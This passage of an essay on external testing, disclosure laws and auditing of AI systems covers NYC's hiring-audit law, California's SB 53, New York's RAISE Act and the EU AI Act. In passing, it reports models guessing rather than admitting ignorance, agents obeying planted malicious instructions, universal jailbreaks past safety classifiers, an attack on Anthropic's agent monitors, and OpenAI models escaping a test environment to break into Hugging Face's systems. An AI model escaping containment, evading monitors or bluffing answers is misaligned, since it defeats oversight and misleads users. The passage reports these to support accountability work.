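Other testers measure faults in the models themselves. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, asks models difficult factual questions and records how often they guess, rather than admit they don't know, when they can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of those cases. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

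The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it does not measure how often a user will get a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other ten, giving about six wrong answers. A second model answers only 40 correctly but guesses on 11% of the other 60, giving about seven. A user might reasonably prefer the first model, although its guessing rate is about five times as high.

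Google's products seem to have improved. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model. This is one of the few cases where the same tester has measured the same fault in successive products from a named company. But Artificial Analysis also named OpenAI and Anthropic, whose latest models still guess at least half the time, so being named cannot fully explain Google's improvement. Google may have decided that the problem was worth solving. OpenAI had less reason to worry about its reputation, since the article that reported its 59% also ranked Astra second in the world overall.

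There is less evidence about whether chatbots have improved their answers to voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked practical questions, such as how to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

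Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the ordinary website. That is a fair objection to a test of what voters see, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, though no published re-test appears to have checked this.

The delay does more harm than usual in an election, because a voter whom a chatbot sends to the wrong polling place cannot try again when the chatbot improves. The next national election is two years away, and by then the companies will have replaced these models. A new test will be needed to find out whether the replacements have the same fault.

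### Why companies still choose Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an unfavourable comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, 2025) reported that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

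American businesses have kept adopting Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They call the models a security risk and say removing them later would take years.

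These businesses may know and care about the flaws but have other reasons for choosing the models. According to the chairmen's report, the models are popular because they are cheap, work well, and can be downloaded and adapted to a business's needs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also add safeguards, and it may be using the model for a task where the published flaws hardly matter. It may also have chosen a different Chinese model from the ones NIST tested.

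A well-informed company could still choose the riskier model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese model saves it $500,000 a year, and that the chance of a serious attack is 4% a year with this model and 1% with an American one. If an attack would cost $5 million, the extra risk costs $150,000 a year on average, so the company is $350,000 better off with the Chinese model. If four-fifths of the damage would fall on its customers, the company's own share of the extra risk is only $30,000. Publishing better test results would not change this decision. A lower price for the American model might, as might a law making the company pay for its customers' losses.

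Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that unclear ownership of AI systems leaves open whether the companies that develop them or their customers should be accountable.

The US government is also not a neutral tester, since it wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. This interest does not make NIST's measurements wrong, but buyers might discount them. Rather than leave the decision to buyers, the chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American models that businesses can download.

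### Reputation without lost sales

A developer may see no reason to repair its product if customers keep buying it, but firms can care about their reputations even when sales hold up. Studies of hospitals, workplaces and restaurants separate the effects of sales and reputation better than anything yet published about AI.

In 2001 a group of employers in Wisconsin published a report comparing the quality of care at 24 hospitals. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these hospitals with others in the state. The researchers randomly assigned the others to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. This separated the effect of learning about a problem from the effect of others learning about it. The publicly named hospitals did more to improve, especially in areas where they had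 scored badly.

A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), found that childbirth care had improved more at the named hospitals than at the others. The report affected what local people thought of the hospitals but did not significantly change how many patients each one attracted. Managers therefore seem to have acted either to protect their hospitals' reputations or because they wrongly expected to lose patients. However, the named hospitals were all in the same part of the state and were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

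Publicity can also affect firms it does not name. From 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations, generally when the fine was above a certain amount. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the effects of fines just above and just below this cut-off. The violations were about equally bad, but OSHA issued press releases only for those above the cut-off. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations than those near a workplace fined just below the cut-off. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

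Customers probably had little to do with this, since few people ask about a factory's safety record before buying its products. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were more worried about trouble with their own workers. Nearby employers also learned from the press releases that inspectors were active and were imposing large fines. AI rankings aren't backed by fines, so they would probably have a smaller effect.

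Restaurant hygiene grades were long the most famous example of publicity that worked. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade, usually A, B or C, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. The threat of lost sales could have driven the improvement, as reputation did in Wisconsin, because a customer who sees a C in the window can easily walk to the restaurant next door.

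*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the fall in illness with better data, and the apparent benefit of grading disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other counties in southern California showed the same apparent benefit without changing their grading. Kitchens may still have become cleaner, but the higher inspection scores are weak evidence of this, because an inspector may hesitate to give a B to a restaurant that is one point short of an A.

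Rankings of AI companies have the same problem. A developer can raise its safety score by publishing a whistleblowing policy without changing how often its chatbot directs voters to the wrong polling place.

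## Disclosure laws and official testing of AI

A disclosure law is harder for an AI company to refuse than a ranking's questionnaire. New York City was the first place to make employers publish audits of commercial hiring software. Its rule has applied since July 2023, long enough for researchers and a state official to check how well it works.

### Bias audits in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, but exempts everyday tools such as spreadsheets and junk email filters. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

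The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. Suppose the tool passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. A rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer complies by publishing the figure, even if it is 0.2. The employer may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

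The disclosures were meant to steer job seekers away from employers with unfair tools, which would give employers and their suppliers a reason to use fairer ones. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer that posts nothing may have no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Researchers can therefore count the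 employers that comply but can't tell how many don't, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, but the employers that published them may not be typical. Employers with the worst results had the strongest reason not to publish, because a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low ratio as evidence of discrimination. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more.

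The law also put the duty on employers, although most of them rent the software from the company that built it. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a developer based elsewhere. An auditor hired by the employer may never see the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

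Job seekers got little out of the audits that did appear. The city keeps no central register, so an applicant has to search each employer's website. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of work by the consumer group and two research institutions, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. An applicant who finds an audit with poor results can't compare them with the record of the employer's human reviewers, since no law makes employers publish how biased those reviewers are.

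### The Comptroller checks the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. But applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, let alone whether the employer gave the software's score more weight than any other factor. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that DCWP received very few in the first two years. Britain's 1860 food law failed for much the same reason, since it relied on customers to report problems they could not detect.

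In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of those two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

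The 17 possible breaches are unproven, and several may belong to the same company. But the Comptroller also found that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, so its single finding is weak evidence of how many employers complied.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to have employers demonstrate their tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it now has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools in case DCWP contacts them. However, DCWP is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and no fine under the hiring law appears to be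 public yet.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about the software but doesn't require an audit. When judging a discrimination claim, courts there may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. This gives a rejected applicant grounds for a claim even if the employer published nothing and meant no harm. But the Illinois law doesn't specify how large a difference counts as discrimination, and the state has postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees.

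### Laws for the most powerful models

Three newer laws apply to the developers themselves. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California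 and 72 hours in New York. California also requires them to assess the risks from models they use internally and send the state a summary every quarter (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

The European law covers many more developers. All of them must document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for openly released models. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Most of the leading Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

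| | California (SB 53) | New York State (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer | The developer | The developer; the EU's AI Office can also test |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the EU for its own tests |
| Stated requirement | The developer's own published framework | The developer's own published framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
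| Who settles disputes | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe, 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. Neither state law lets an injured person sue over a breach, but California's companion chatbot law does.

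These laws also do not cover most of the faults that outsiders have exposed. They exclude chatbot errors such as an invented court case or a wrong polling place because these do not threaten 50 lives. They also exclude most software for sepsis alerts and police face searches because it is not a general-purpose model.

### Keeping a promise and meeting a limit

The two state laws punish a developer for breaking its own rules. Suppose a company releases a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company has broken the law if its framework promised not to release such a model, but probably hasn't if the framework promised only to "take appropriate measures". The laws therefore give developers a reason to make their promises vague.

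A company can also change a promise it no longer wants to keep, though California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous, and a law like California's would not have stopped them.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's, which removed the prohibition. "Unreasonable" would have been hard to define, but courts routinely apply the word to cars and medicines.

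The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks whether or not they have promised to, so a company can't escape this duty by writing a weak policy. But the law doesn't set a numerical limit on risk, and the code of practice asks each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can reject criteria it finds too lax, but until it does so in a published decision, developers have little guidance on where the limit is.

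A duty to follow a published policy is still worth having because it lets a state punish a company that advertises safeguards it does not use. It may also produce evidence that legislators can use to set a limit later.

### Official testers

Government bodies that test AI models at public expense are the closest equivalent to Britain's public analysts. Of the three main bodies, only the European one has comparable legal powers.

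The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from a developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. A developer that refuses faces the same maximum fine as for breaking its other duties. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, which gives outside researchers an indirect route to an official investigation. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not have to publish its test results and must protect trade secrets.

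The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, rely on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave both institutes non-public versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, government testers found ways around the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks" that worked on many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Neither company had to be publicly embarrassed into making these changes, but both had chosen to cooperate.

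A tester who depends on an invitation may also hesitate to publish bad news. When the British institute released its first results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by color. It has since published some results under the models' real names. CAISI's harshest public report was about DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and test, so CAISI did not risk losing access by criticizing them.

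At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But each company sets its own limits on risk, and the commitments contain no penalty for a company that decides outside testing is not appropriate.

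### Auditors and inspectors inside companies

Most proposals to strengthen outside testing are meant to give testers better access, protect their independence, or make sure someone acts on their findings. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check the leading developers' safety claims, with four levels of assurance that indicate how much to trust the results. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly test a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. At the next level, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

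The grades would make it harder for a company to pass off a brief test as a full inspection, but they would not remove the conflict of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors disclose their financial ties, imposing a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and exploring other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. New York City's hiring law shows why this might matter, since the only official check on its auditors found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17.

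Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit whether they are complying, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor would check the developer against its own framework, so a vague framework would still be easy to satisfy. The European code of practice also calls for independent evaluators, but it exempts a developer that has looked for qualified ones and found none, or whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

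Charnock and colleagues propose going further by placing assessors inside the company, with about the same access as its own safety staff. They compare this with inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An assessor on site can see how a developer uses its models internally, which tests of the public product can't reveal.

Outside assessors have run two early trials. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assessors could not question the model involved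 or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The company's board, and eventually a government body, would hear about serious problems that managers had not fixed.

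This would be a big improvement on testing a finished product from outside. Developers worry that assessors might learn trade secrets or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Supervision, confidentiality terms and waiting periods could reduce the first risk, and uncovering such problems is part of the purpose of an assessment. The more serious weakness is that a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a meatpacker can't sell across state lines without inspection.

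### Reporting flaws without getting into trouble

Researchers and ordinary users find many flaws outside formal audits. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting such flaws. They found that many researchers did not know which system to use, and some did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53.

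A flaw can also affect several companies, as when the same trick gets past the safeguards of many chatbots. The researcher has to fill in a separate form for each company, because those who receive reports do not usually pass them on. FLARE-AI is a form that can send one standard report to several developers and public databases. It has a few required questions and adds others to suit the type of flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the exact version of the model and whether the user had reached it through a website, another company's product or a programming interface. Most existing forms identify the model only by name.

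A better reporting form should speed up repairs by companies that want to make them. It does nothing about a company that ignores the report, unless the report also reaches a regulator or the public. Nine of the 12 existing systems allow public disclosure, so most researchers could still publish later, as the Gender Shades researchers did after giving seven weeks' notice.

Testers also need legal protection. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *The Lancet* could take that risk for Hassall, but a graduate student has no such backer. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", rules that protect people who test in good faith. Testers would have to follow accepted practice to be protected, so someone who stole users' data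 could not claim to be doing research. A company could offer this protection in its own terms without waiting for a law, but only a law could bind companies that don't want their products tested.

### Can anyone test a product that keeps changing?

Developers fairly complain that a published result may describe a model they have already replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and expire automatically when those conditions change. Automated tests could run continuously on the parts of a system that change quickly, with less frequent human review of the parts that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. New York City's annual audit would be a poor fit for a model that changes every month. But frequent change is also a reason to test more, since updates can introduce faults as well as fix them.

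A test can also lose its value if its questions end up in a model's training data, because the model may then remember the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Testers can keep some questions secret, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes, and let trusted researchers inspect the details they withhold from the public. But secrecy makes it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair question. To address this, a regulator could retire and publish a batch of questions after each round, then write new ones.

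Secrecy also helps reduce the risk that published findings will teach people how to misuse a model. Testers can report that a model gave dangerous instructions in 30 of 100 attempts, which buyers and regulators need to know, and share the prompts that worked only with the developer, who needs them. The risk of misuse is a good reason to delay or shorten a report, but a weak reason to leave out the company's name. For many faults, such as wrong voting information, publishing the details would not create this risk.

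The cost of testing a model depends on who does it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough outside test costs $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the American state laws, but it could ruin a start-up. If 1,000 businesses each spent $20,000 testing the same model themselves, they would spend $20 million in total, and much of their work would be identical. With an outside test to build on, they would still need some tests of their own, as hospitals do with sepsis alerts, but they would not all have to start from nothing.

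### Deciding what counts as good enough

The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed standard for how good an AI system's output has to be. Britain did not set a legal limit for milk until 1901, even though Victorian chemists could roughly agree on what a sample contained. A chatbot answers questions on every subject, and experts often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, biased or merely unhelpful.

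Some outputs are much easier to judge than others. Testers can look up whether a court decision exists or whether the address given for a polling place is correct. A legislature could set limits for narrow uses like these without defining a good answer in general. It could also copy the British milk rule and treat a bad result as evidence against the seller, who could then try to prove that the product was sound. A developer might show, for example, that the testers used settings that no customer would.

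Even a simple limit on errors requires a large enough test to enforce it fairly. Suppose the law allows a chatbot to get 5% of voting questions wrong, and it gets 14 out of 200 wrong, or 7%. A chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 5% would do at least that badly about one time in eight, so a court should hesitate to fine the company. If it got 140 out of 2,000 wrong, the rate would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Inspectors could seldom afford to buy 2,000 samples of milk from one dairy. A program can ask a chatbot 2,000 questions in an afternoon, although someone still has to write them and check the answers.

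A numerical limit would also give developers a target, as it did for the dairymen who learned to blend milk that barely passed. A company could improve its model's answers to the kinds of questions on the official test and neglect the rest. Changing the questions regularly would help, as long as they still measured something users cared about.

Even a perfect test would not settle other disagreements. The dispute over COMPAS, for example, was mainly about what makes a risk score fair. New York City left that question open by requiring employers to publish an impact ratio without setting a minimum. Testers can measure the ratio, but a legislature or court has to decide what ratio is acceptable.
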